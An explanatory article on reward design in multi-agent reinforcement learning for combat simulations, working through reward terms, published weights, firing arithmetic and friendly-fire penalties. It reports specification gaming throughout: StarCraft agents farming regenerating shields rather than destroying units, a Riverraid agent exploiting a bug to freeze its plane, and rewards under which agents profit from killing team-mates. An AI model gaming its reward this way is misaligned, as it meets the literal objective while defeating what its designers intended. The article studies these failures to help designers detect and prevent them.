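# Reward design and specification gaming in multi-agent combat simulations

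## What are agents in combat simulations trained to do, and what is specification gaming?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and the training procedure changes the program so that it earns higher scores. People usually write the reward function by hand. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train agents for simulated battles, where each agent is a program that controls one unit, such as a fighter aircraft or a soldier. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded teams for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. Dharna, Lu and colleagues report in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that teams learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover, and shoot the shields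 down again.

### The training loop

An episode is one simulated battle from start to finish, which the simulator advances in short steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which might include its own position, speed and remaining ammunition, and the distance and bearing of the nearest enemy. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action such as a turn, a change of speed or a shot. The simulator then computes what happens next, and the reward function returns a number. After enough steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable, and the agent fights the next battles with the adjusted policy. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) train fighter agents this way in a two-dimensional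 simulator with flight dynamics based on the Rafale, a French combat aircraft. Each step there typically covers a tenth of a second, so a five-minute fight would take 3,000 steps.

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 200 for a victory 100 steps away counts as about 73 now, and the same victory 500 steps away counts as little more than 1. Since chance affects most simulated battles, the measure for comparing policies is the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. The designers' preferences affect the expected return only if they are written into the rewards or the simulator's rules.

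With several agents the loop runs for all of them at once, and the usual mathematical description is a Markov game. Every agent has its own observations, actions and reward function, and the next state of the battle depends on what all of them do together. Agent i's policy should maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, **a**ₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where E stands for the average over episodes, sₜ is the state at step t, **a**ₜ is the list of everybody's actions and Rⁱ is agent i's reward function. Designers can give all members of a team the same Rⁱ, so that they gain and lose together, or give each member its own, in which case one agent's gain may come at a team-mate's expense. Either way the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. Those are usually still changing during training, so a manoeuvre that earned a high return last week may earn a poor one now.

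### Who builds these simulations

Pilot training is one of the older reasons for training agents in combat simulations. Källström, who worked at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, and Heintz described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software* (2019). Live exercises are short of money, airspace and aircraft that resemble the enemy's, so training centres use computer-controlled opponents. The instructors who know how a good opponent behaves often cannot program that behaviour themselves. Källström and Heintz wanted instructors to state goals and let the agents learn how to behave.

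*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) continues this work by connecting trained fighter agents to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool, so that people can fly against or alongside them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, reports that agents with a team-level reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training.

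Defence analysts use the same techniques for a different purpose. Selmonaj and colleagues, two of whom work at the Swiss defence procurement agency Armasuisse, use agents to look for courses of action (ways of carrying out a mission) in simulation, where failure has no real consequences. Other agents are trained to play games in their own right, or on academic benchmarks such as the StarCraft challenge, which exist mainly so that researchers can compare learning algorithms.

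How much an agent's odd behaviour matters depends on which of these purposes the simulation serves. A benchmark score can still be useful despite some odd behaviour. The problem is worse if an analyst mistakes a quirk of the reward function for a tactical discovery, or if a student pilot practises against an opponent unlike any real pilot.

### Sparse reward and shaping

The obvious reward for a battle is its result, with plus one for a win, minus one for a loss, and nothing in between. This is called a sparse reward because it arrives only for rare events. It is hard to get badly wrong because it stays close to what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical advantage for two-player fighting games, which are zero-sum under a win-or-lose reward and so have at least one pair of policies that no opponent can exploit.

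Agents learn little from such a signal. A new policy acts more or less at random and loses nearly every battle against a competent opponent. If every episode ends with the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one action over another. When a win does come, a single reward covers thousands of steps by several agents, so a pointless turn gets credit along with the shot that decided the fight. Working out which agent's action caused the result is called the credit assignment problem. Källström and Heintz listed it among the main obstacles in air combat, along with the computing power needed to run a realistic simulator for so many episodes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, still describes sparse reward and delayed credit as a common difficulty.

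Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. In the fighting games of *Reinforcement Learning*, the shaped reward is a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage received, plus a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing, and users can change the weights to make the agent more or less aggressive. Papers differ in how much shaping they keep in a "sparse" setting. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 200 for winning a StarCraft battle in both its dense and sparse versions, and the sparse version still gives feedback when a unit on either side dies. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) bases the main reward in its StarCraft battles only on the outcome, so damage along the way earns nothing.

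It has become less clear whether shaping is necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online war game that reached superhuman play on win-or-lose reward alone, even though its games against itself lasted about 730 turns. Shaping helped early on. In a comparison with four training runs per reward, the shaped runs led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, which corresponds to winning roughly 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, and the best run without shaping ranked above two of the four shaped runs.

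By contrast, the developers of the previous best agent for the same game had reported that, without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Their shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. More training may explain part of the disagreement, since the final 2026 agent saw about ten times as many frames as the runs in the comparison. Self-play probably helps too, because an agent that fights copies of itself wins about half the time and so always has wins to learn from. A group with a slow simulator and a scripted enemy has neither advantage. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) states more generally that agents often need dense rewards to find a sparse objective within a practical amount of training.

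The drawback of shaping is that the agent maximises something other than the result of the battle. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but other forms can change it.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking. They attribute the problem to the specification, since the learning algorithm has worked as it should, and note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. They add that loopholes matter little to someone who only wants to test algorithms, but are a problem for someone who wants the task done.

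A formal version came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, a true one that expresses the intended objective and a proxy that the agent trains on. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

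J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a regenerating shield of 50, and the proxy gives one point per point of damage. Ignoring discounting and any bonus for kills, an agent earns 150 for destroying the enemy and 500 for stripping its shield ten times without destroying it. If the true reward counts only destroyed enemies, these two policies make the pair hackable.

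The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies (including those that choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same value. Practically any simplified combat reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but they note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never come near the policies that make the proxy hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell anyone whether the trained policy does good or harm.

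*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is easier to use. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In a combat simulation, the reference policy could be the scripted pilot that the learning agent was supposed to replace. The proxy would then be hackable if the agent that maximises it fights worse than the scripted pilot.

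Agents can exploit either the reward formula or the simulator. Farming shields is legal in StarCraft, and the mistake lies in what the designers chose to reward. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug or a missing rule. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found an example in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents kept the plane safe by triggering a bug that halts it at the start of the level while the simulation continues. Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of gaming by whether the fix is a new reward formula or a change to the environment, such as a bug fix or an explicit rule. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the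 task.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a counterpart to reward hacking for inaccurate simulators. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the real dynamics with the modelled ones. The model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Correcting the weights of a reward function does not fix this kind of error. Skalse and colleagues showed that a usable, unhackable proxy reward exists for a finite set of policies, given a small condition that was missing from their theorem and that the 2026 paper adds. The same conditions do not guarantee a usable, unexploitable simulator.

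Both kinds of gaming differ from a failure to learn. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish what the designers want (the ideal specification), what they wrote down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). A system that games its specification does what the designers wrote down, which differs from what they wanted, whereas a system that fails to learn does not do even what they wrote down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. If the reward climbs while the win rate does not, the reward function is suspect. If learning is unstable or never starts, one likely cause is a bug in the observations.

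In combat simulations, it can be hard to tell specification gaming from failed learning just by watching an agent. An agent that never fires may have found the best policy under a reward that penalises firing too heavily, or it may have stopped exploring before it learned to aim. One check is to script the intended behaviour and compute its return under the same reward function. If the script earns more than the trained agent, training failed to find a better policy. If it earns less, the reward function is at fault. The trained policy need not be optimal to count as gaming, and Skalse and colleagues note that some well-known examples are not optimal even under the proxy reward.

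### Types of misspecified reward

Pan and colleagues sorted reward errors into three types and built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured whether the true reward fell. Except for the shield case, the combat examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | What is wrong | Combat illustration | Proxies where true reward fell |
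|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right terms, with the wrong relative sizes | A penalty for hitting allies that is too small beside the reward for hitting enemies | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the intended one | Damage dealt stands in for enemies defeated, as with the StarCraft shields | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The right quantity, measured over too small an area or time | Counting allied losses only within the agent's own sensor range | 1 of 1 |

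Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the types, and they may understate the harm from misweighting. One of the three misweighted proxies in the harmless column gave too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid. Using larger networks with this proxy did no harm, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

How far a reward's weights can be off before it becomes hackable depends on the true values. Skalse and colleagues show this with a room-cleaning robot, and the same arithmetic applies to targets. Suppose three targets are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy gives 1 for each, and a policy is simply a choice of which targets to destroy. The proxy never reverses a true ranking. It ranks any two targets above any one, and even the two least valuable are worth 2.5 together, more than the most valuable alone. If the third target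 is instead worth 3, the proxy still ranks the other two above it, by 2 to 1, although they are truly worth less, 2.5 against 3. The proxy is now hackable. Its formula is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from the formula alone whether it is hackable.

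## What goes into a combat reward, and when do its weights make firing worthwhile?

Most combat rewards are weighted sums. The designers choose some terms, such as enemies destroyed or missiles launched, give each term a weight, and add everything up at each step:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open air-combat simulator that lets users set these weights in a configuration file, where a weight of zero switches a term off. The simulator can also report each term separately, which helps when it is unclear why an agent earned a high reward.

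Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can make training more or less stable. The best policy depends on how each weight compares with the others in the same formula, so a kill reward of 200 in one paper and 1 in another may lead to the same behavior.

### The usual terms

One common reward term is the result of the battle. *TABX* (2026), a fast simulator for team battles, gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) offer the same values as an option. Their default reward is for damage, kills and winning, and they encourage researchers to keep it so that results stay comparable. The StarCraft challenge counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat, so a team cannot avoid losing by hiding.

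Many designers also reward damage. *ACE*, Greco's master's thesis on one-on-one dogfights, gives a reward of 30 for a hit and 250 for destroying the opponent. *TABX* bases its reward on the change in the difference between the two teams' average health, with each unit's health measured as a fraction of its maximum, so healing an ally also earns reward.

Some kill rewards depend on how the agent made the kill. In the two-dimensional fighter simulator described earlier, Selmonaj and colleagues give between 1 and 2 for a kill. In a follow-up with three-dimensional flight, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), the reward ranges from 1 to 10. Both rewards are higher for attacks from behind, where the enemy has little chance to shoot back.

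The penalty for an agent's own death is often the same size as the kill reward. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), a report on training in an open air-combat environment, uses +200 for a kill and −200 for a death. Greco also mirrors the damage term, subtracting 30 for each hit the agent suffers.

Many simulators need no friendly-fire penalty because their rules make friendly fire impossible. In the StarCraft challenge, the attack action accepts only enemies as targets. *Team Battle*, a tutorial for the multi-agent simulation library Abmarl, lists which teams each team can hit. Where friendly fire can happen, some designers penalize it directly and others penalize the risk of it. In their two-dimensional simulation, Selmonaj and colleagues subtract 2 from an agent's reward when it destroys an ally. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, subtract 10 as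 soon as an ally enters a robot's shooting zone, the same penalty as for hitting an obstacle or the boundary. Their robots control only their movement and turning, so the penalty trains them to point the laser away from team-mates. Robots also receive this penalty more often than they would receive one for actual hits, which gives them more to learn from.

Designers penalise ammunition use in several ways. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) sets a penalty for each missile and each countermeasure (a defence that neutralises an incoming missile) used. Sun and Tan offer a separate penalty for duplicate launches. Abmarl subtracts 0.1 for an attack that hits nobody but applies no penalty for one that succeeds.

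Selmonaj and colleagues include ammunition in the kill reward of their two-dimensional reward, and say they want to encourage efficiency. But the printed formula adds the share of ammunition already used, so a kill earns slightly more when the agent has fired more rounds. With 200 cannon rounds and 5 rockets, each round used adds about 0.005. This may be a notation error.

Time terms are usually small per-step penalties that push agents to finish the fight. Greco subtracts 0.08 per step and Abmarl subtracts 0.01. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) instead adds 0.02 if the aircraft release their weapons within the mission's time window.

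Aiming geometry gives an agent feedback long before its first hit. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, pay this amount at every step, before weighting:

(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

Here θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and D is a fixed range. The term is close to 1 when the aircraft points straight at a nearby enemy, half as large when the enemy is directly to one side, and zero when the aircraft flies directly away. The reward in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* is the sum of the team's advantages in angle and airspeed, with no term for kills.

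The largest penalties are often for crashing or leaving the arena. Greco subtracts 5,000 for crashing or flying outside the altitude limits, 20 times the reward for destroying the opponent. In a two-dimensional simulation, Selmonaj and colleagues subtract 5 for leaving the arena. They explain that agents may leave less often than they die or hit an ally, so a small penalty would have little influence on training.

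### Published weights

The table gives the main numbers from nine rewards. Step length differs between simulators. Greco tests two rewards, and the table shows the one that is not zero-sum.

| Reward | Enemy losses or victory | Own losses or defeat | Other terms | Friendly fire priced? | Ammunition priced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, 2D fight policy | Kill +1 to +2 | Death −2 | Leaving the arena −5 | Yes, −2 per ally killed | Only inside the kill reward |
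| Selmonaj and colleagues, 3D attack policy | Kill +1 to +10 | Death or crash −5 | Low altitude −1; good position up to +0.01 per step | No | No |
| *Light Aircraft Game* | Kill +200 | Shot down −200 | Crash −200; low altitude and low speed, −1 to 0 each; position | No | No |
| Greco | Hit +30; destruction +250 | Hit −30; destruction −250 | Crash −5,000; enemy in weapon range +4 per step, and −4 when the roles are reversed; time −0.08 per step | No (one-on-one) | No |
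| *TABX* | Win +1; one enemy's full health +1/(number of enemies) | Loss −1; one ally's full health −1/(number of allies) | None | Only through allied health | No |
| Abmarl | Kill +1 | Death −1 | Failed move −0.1; time −0.01 per step | No (the rules prevent it) | Yes, −0.1 per miss |
| Li and colleagues, after weighting | Win +300 | Loss −300 | Aiming up to +0.4 per step; incoming missile down to −0.3 per step | No | No |
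| Li and Zhao, attacking team | None | None | Hitting an obstacle or boundary −10; aim and distance | Yes, −10 when an ally enters the shooting zone | No |
| *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* | All target value destroyed +0.40 | All crewed aircraft survive +0.35 | Exposure to defences up to −0.10; fuel up to −0.05; timely weapon release +0.02 | No | Yes, expendable aircraft up to −0.08 |

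Only two of the nine rewards explicitly penalize friendly fire, and neither of those also has a general penalty for each shot. Leaving out a friendly-fire penalty is harmless in a one-on-one duel, where an agent has no allies to hit, but it matters more when designers move agents to another setting. Selmonaj and colleagues train their three-dimensional control policies in duels and then use them in three-against-three battles. The commander policy, which tells each aircraft whether to attack, take up a position or defend, has no friendly-fire term either. If a cannon burst can hit a team-mate in those battles, nothing in the reward directly discourages it.

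In *TABX*, any fall in an ally's health lowers the shared reward, whoever caused it. Where friendly fire is possible, this kind of reward therefore penalizes its damage at the same rate as damage from enemy fire.

The weights alone can be misleading because the terms differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues give weights of 0.3 to the result, 0.4 to aiming and 0.3 to missile threats, but the result term is worth 1,000 before weighting and the aiming term at most 1 per step. Ignoring discounting, an agent would need 750 steps of perfect aim to earn as much as one victory. They say they chose the weights empirically and kept them fixed across all experiments.

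Some papers don't publish their reward weights. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewards for winning, losing, killing and dying only as symbols. It reports that the average reward per episode rose from about −450 to about 950 in two-against-two battles, but without the weights a reader cannot tell how much of the increase came from kills.

### Exchange rates

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate, which is how much of one outcome offsets another. In the two-dimensional reward of Selmonaj and colleagues, killing an enemy adds 1 to 2 and killing an ally subtracts 2, so one or two enemy kills offset one dead ally. They wanted the penalties for dying and for killing an ally to outweigh the reward for a kill, but at the top of the kill range the penalty for killing an ally only equals that reward.

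The three-dimensional attack policy loses 5 for its own death and gains 1 to 10 for a kill, depending on its position when it makes the kill. If both aircraft go down, the net reward ranges from −4 to +5, so a well-positioned kill can earn a net gain even if the agent dies. Designers of a training opponent for student pilots may not want this, since real pilots value their lives more highly.

Exchange rates can also change with the size of the force. In the mission-planning reward, each scenario has four or six crewed aircraft, and the survival term counts the fraction that survive. Losing one aircraft out of four lowers the reward by 0.35/4, or about 0.088, which is as much as the agent earns for destroying 22% of the target value. With six aircraft, the same loss lowers it by 0.058, equivalent to about 15% of the target value. This difference probably doesn't reflect anyone's view of what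 a crew's life is worth. The designers also set a separate hard limit that treats the loss of even one crewed aircraft as a violation.

*TABX* works the same way. If three allies face six enemies, losing an ally at full health subtracts 1/3 from the reward and killing an enemy at full health adds 1/6. Two kills therefore offset one loss, whereas in an even battle one kill is enough. These figures exclude the reward for winning.

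The relative weights of event and per-step rewards are the easiest to overlook. The three-dimensional attack policy can earn 0.01 per step for holding a good position, and the simulator runs 100 steps per second of flight. Without discounting, holding a perfect position for one second would earn as much as the lowest-reward kill, and ten seconds would match the highest-reward kill. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the total to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, even if the policy holds the position forever.

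### When does a shot pay?

Exchange rates compare outcomes that have already happened. An agent deciding whether to fire also has to consider how likely each outcome is. Write p_e for the chance that the shot kills an enemy and p_f for the chance that it kills an ally. K is the kill reward, F the size of the friendly-fire penalty and c the cost of the shot. If holding fire earns nothing, the average gain from firing is

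p_e × K − p_f × F − c,

and the shot pays when

p_e × K > p_f × F + c.

The two chances do not have to be independent, because average rewards add up either way. If one shot can hit several units, p_e and p_f become the expected numbers of enemies and allies killed.

In the two-dimensional simulator of Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, a cannon may destroy each unit inside a cone, with a probability of 70% for the more agile of the two aircraft types. If the cone contains one enemy and one ally, firing gains 0.7 × K − 0.7 × 2 on average, which is −0.7 for the lowest kill reward and zero for the highest. With two enemies and one ally, the average gain is between 0 and 1.4. The agent would then do well to fire at any kill reward above the lowest, despite a 70% chance of killing its team-mate.

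Abmarl's game penalizes only missed attacks, so attacking has a positive expected reward when p_e × 1 > (1 − p_e) × 0.1, where p_e is the chance of a hit. The break-even chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Attacks always succeed when an enemy is within reach, so agents can easily exceed that chance by checking whether anyone is next to them.

For an example with all three prices, take K = 1, F = 2 and c = 0.01. An untrained agent fires in more or less random directions and has a 2% chance of killing an enemy and a 2% chance of killing an ally. Each shot gains on average

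0.02 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 − 0.01 = −0.03.

After training, the agent kills an enemy with half its shots and still kills an ally with 2% of them:

0.5 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 − 0.01 = +0.45.

So the same weights encourage the untrained agent to hold fire and the trained agent to shoot. With p_f at 2%, firing becomes worthwhile once p_e passes 5%.

Raising the enemy hit rate from 2% to 5% is difficult. In 100 shots, the untrained agent kills two enemies and two allies on average, for a net loss of 3 points. Random variation hides this loss at first. If the two kinds of hit are independent, it takes about 440 shots for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. A training run can easily include that many, so the agent learns fairly soon that firing lowers its reward, and it fires less. It then has fewer chances to learn which shots work, and may never learn that firing would be worthwhile with better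 aim.

One way around this is an aiming reward, which can raise p_e without the agent firing. Another is to start with easier targets. Selmonaj and colleagues begin training against opponents that hover in a fixed position, which makes early hits more likely, and bring in opponents that move and fight back once the agent has learned to aim. They found that this sequence worked better than starting against a scripted fighter, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from more accurate firing.

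### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule counts only the immediate rewards, whereas training maximises the return over the whole episode. A dead enemy can no longer shoot, a dead ally can no longer help, and the agent cannot use the same round twice. Write V_e for how much the agent's later return improves when an enemy dies, V_f for how much it worsens when an ally dies, and V_c for what the round would have been worth later. The rule then becomes

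p_e × (K + V_e) > p_f × (F + V_f) + c + V_c.

These extra values can reverse the decision. The three-dimensional defend policy of Selmonaj and colleagues gives no reward for a kill and subtracts 0.5 for each shot, so firing is never worthwhile under the simple rule. But the agent also loses 5 if the enemy shoots it down. If a shot has an 80% chance of destroying the enemy and everything else stays equal, firing is worthwhile when 0.8 × V_e exceeds 0.5, which means V_e must exceed 0.625. It does when the enemy has more than a 12.5% chance of killing the agent later. An agent could therefore learn to shoot in self-defence without any kill reward.

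V_e can also be negative. If an agent earns a steady reward for aiming at a living enemy, the kill ends that income.

Discounting matters most for slow weapons, because the agent receives the ammunition penalty at launch but the kill reward only when the missile arrives. In one test by Sun and Tan, a missile took 28 seconds to reach its target, or 70 steps at their simulator's rate of one decision every 0.4 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a kill after that delay is worth about half its full reward at launch. With γ = 0.95, it is worth less than 3%. Using the example's weights and again setting p_f to 2%, the break-even chance of a kill for this missile would be about 6% with γ = 0.99 and 40% with γ = 0.95. A designer who sees agents holding back missiles might therefore blame the ammunition penalty when the discount factor is the cause.

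The opponent's reply is harder to put into a formula. Enemies may turn away or shoot back after a launch, and in self-play they get better at both as training continues, so p_e falls even if the agent's aim stays the same. In the two-dimensional simulator, most of the remaining losses came from aircraft that flew straight at each other and fired at the same time, with equal chances of a kill. Holding fire then would not save the agent, because the enemy would shoot anyway. The better decision was to avoid the head-on approach several seconds earlier, which a rule about single shots cannot capture.

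### Checking the weights before training

Researchers on automated driving face a similar problem because their rewards have to balance progress against collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues set out eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to 19 publications, and found several common design faults. Two of the checks can be done by hand and used on combat rewards.

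One check compares trajectories, which are complete records of what happened in an episode. The designer picks two trajectories that people would confidently rank, works out the return of each, and looks at whether the reward gives the same order. Take the two-dimensional fight reward again, in a battle of two against two, and leave out discounting at first:

| What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|
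| Kills both enemies | +2 to +4 |
| Kills one enemy | +1 to +2 |
| Kills both enemies and its team-mate | 0 to +2 |
| Kills nobody and survives | 0 |
| Kills one enemy and its team-mate | −1 to 0 |

The order looks right at the top and bottom of the table but is more doubtful in the middle, where a win in which the agent kills its team-mate generally earns more than a draw in which everybody survives. Someone who measures only the win rate may accept this, but an instructor who wants a believable wingman probably would not.

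Selmonaj and colleagues wanted an agent that kills two opponents and then leaves the arena to end up with a negative total. Without discounting it does, since 4 − 5 = −1 even with the highest kill rewards. But they train with γ = 0.95, which reduces the weight of a later penalty. If the agent makes both kills at the same moment and leaves the arena five steps later, the penalty counts for only 5 × 0.95⁵, or about 3.9, against 4 for the kills. With the lowest kill rewards, the total becomes positive when the agent leaves at least 18 steps after the kills.

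The discount causes a problem only when a single decision leads to both the kills and the exit, such as chasing an enemy towards the edge too fast to turn back. Otherwise, when the agent approaches the boundary, it has already collected its reward for the kills and can still avoid the full penalty by turning away.

The other check is to find indifference points. The designer picks a bad, a middling and a good outcome. For a car, these could be a crash, staying parked and a safe arrival. The designer then calculates the odds at which a gamble between the bad and good outcomes has the same expected reward as getting the middling one for certain, and asks whether a sensible person would accept those odds.

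In combat, the middling outcome can be holding fire. Suppose a shot is certain to kill somebody, and q is the chance that it kills an ally instead of an enemy. Ignoring the cost of the shot, the agent is indifferent when (1 − q) × K = q × F, which gives

q = K / (K + F).

With F = 2 and K between 1 and 2, the indifference point lies between one third and one half. Under this reward, an agent should therefore take a shot that has a 30% chance of killing its team-mate, which few commanders would accept.

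A designer can also use the formula to calculate the penalty F from an acceptable risk q, as F = K × (1 − q)/q. For K = 1, an accepted risk of 5% gives a penalty of 19, and a risk of 1% gives a penalty of 99.

Such penalties make the early stage of training much harder. With F = 99, the untrained agent from the example loses 1.97 per shot instead of 0.03. The trained agent would stop firing too, because a 2% chance of killing an ally now subtracts 1.98 per shot on average, while even a certain kill adds only 1. With p_e at 50%, firing would be worthwhile only if p_f fell below about 0.5%.

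## What happens when friendly fire is punished more heavily?

There is little evidence on whether a heavy friendly-fire penalty stops agents from firing in training, though the arithmetic suggests it could. One air-combat experiment added a second penalty for each friendly kill, and several studies of the game Pommerman examine agents that stop using a weapon because it so often kills them. No published study appears to have trained agents under different friendly-fire penalties and compared the results.

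### Penalising the victim too

Selmonaj and colleagues ran the air-combat experiment in their two-dimensional simulator, with two agents against two scripted opponents. Each team had one agile aircraft with a cannon and rockets, and one slower aircraft with only a longer-range cannon. The opponents carried more ammunition, and a battle lasted at most 300 steps.

The base reward subtracts 2 from an agent that destroys an ally. The variant also subtracts 2 from the destroyed ally. Selmonaj and colleagues evaluated the trained policies over 1,000 battles. They counted a win when both enemies died, a loss when both agents died, and a draw when each team had a survivor at the end.

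Neither reward was clearly better in the training curves. In the evaluation, agents trained with the extra penalty killed slightly fewer allies and died slightly less often, but they also killed slightly fewer enemies and drew notably more often. The base reward performed better overall. The paper shows the event counts and the win, loss and draw rates only in charts without printed values, so the exact size of the trade-off is not available.

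Some of the difference may be chance. If two equally good policies each win about half of 1,000 battles, their win rates will often differ by 2 percentage points. A gap has to reach about 4.5 points to stand out from sampling noise. Rare events are even harder to compare. A drop from 50 friendly kills to 40 would be only about one standard error. Training also adds randomness, and the paper mentions no repeat runs.

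The variant is also a smaller change than it sounds. An aircraft that destroys an ally loses 2 under both rewards, so its break-even point for a shot stays the same. The extra penalty applies only to the aircraft that is shot down. Under the base reward, an agent loses 2 when an enemy destroys it, but when an ally does, it loses only the rewards it would have earned later. With the extra penalty, it loses 2 in both cases.

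An agent penalized for being hit can learn to keep out of its ally's line of fire. It has most of the information it needs, since it observes its nearest ally's position, speed and distance, and the angles that show where the two aircraft are pointing relative to each other. It doesn't observe whether the ally is firing, although it observes this for the nearest enemy. So it could learn to avoid the area in front of an ally, but it would have trouble reacting to a shot.

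Even when the victim could not have avoided the shot, the algorithm tends to make whatever the victim was doing less likely, even if that was a good attack. Allies probably cross each other's line of fire most often when they chase the same target, so agents can easily avoid the penalty by staying further from the fight. This would explain why kills and deaths both fell while draws rose, but Selmonaj and colleagues did not test this explanation.

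The shooter learns very little from the victim's penalty. Each aircraft type has its own policy network, and a team of two contains one of each type, so the penalty trains the network that did not fire. The two networks share one layer, so the penalty can still have some indirect effect on the shooter. A more direct test would subtract 4 from the shooter's reward and nothing from the victim's. The total penalty would be the same, but all of it would apply to the shooter's policy.

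### Is some friendly fire worth accepting?

Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they keep the base reward. They measure performance by the result of the battle, so losing an ally counts only if it changes that result. A team that destroys both enemies wins whether it keeps both of its own aircraft or shoots one of them down.

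Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base reward produces 50 more wins and 20 more friendly kills per 1,000 battles than the reward with the extra penalty, and that all 50 wins would otherwise have been draws. The base reward is then better only for someone who would accept one friendly kill for every 2.5 extra wins. The win rate also doesn't reflect the slightly lower number of deaths under the extra penalty, and some of the new draws under that penalty may have replaced losses.

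A measure that gives weight to allies can reverse the ranking. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) scores rounds of a shooting game with the formula

score = 100 × (share of enemies shot)^1.2 × (share of friendly units not shot)².

In the two-against-two air battles, this formula would give:

| What the team does | Result under the win-loss-draw measure | Score |
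|---|---|---|
| Destroys both enemies, no friendly kill | Win | 100 |
| Destroys one enemy, no friendly kill, at least one agent survives | Draw | 44 |
| Destroys both enemies and one of its own aircraft | Win | 25 |
| Destroys nobody, at least one agent survives | Draw | 0 |

This score ranks a draw with one clean kill above a win with a friendly kill. A team that never fires scores zero, however safe its allies are, because the formula multiplies the two shares. A reader who prefers this measure would need to know which kind of draw became more common, and the win, loss and draw rates do not show that.

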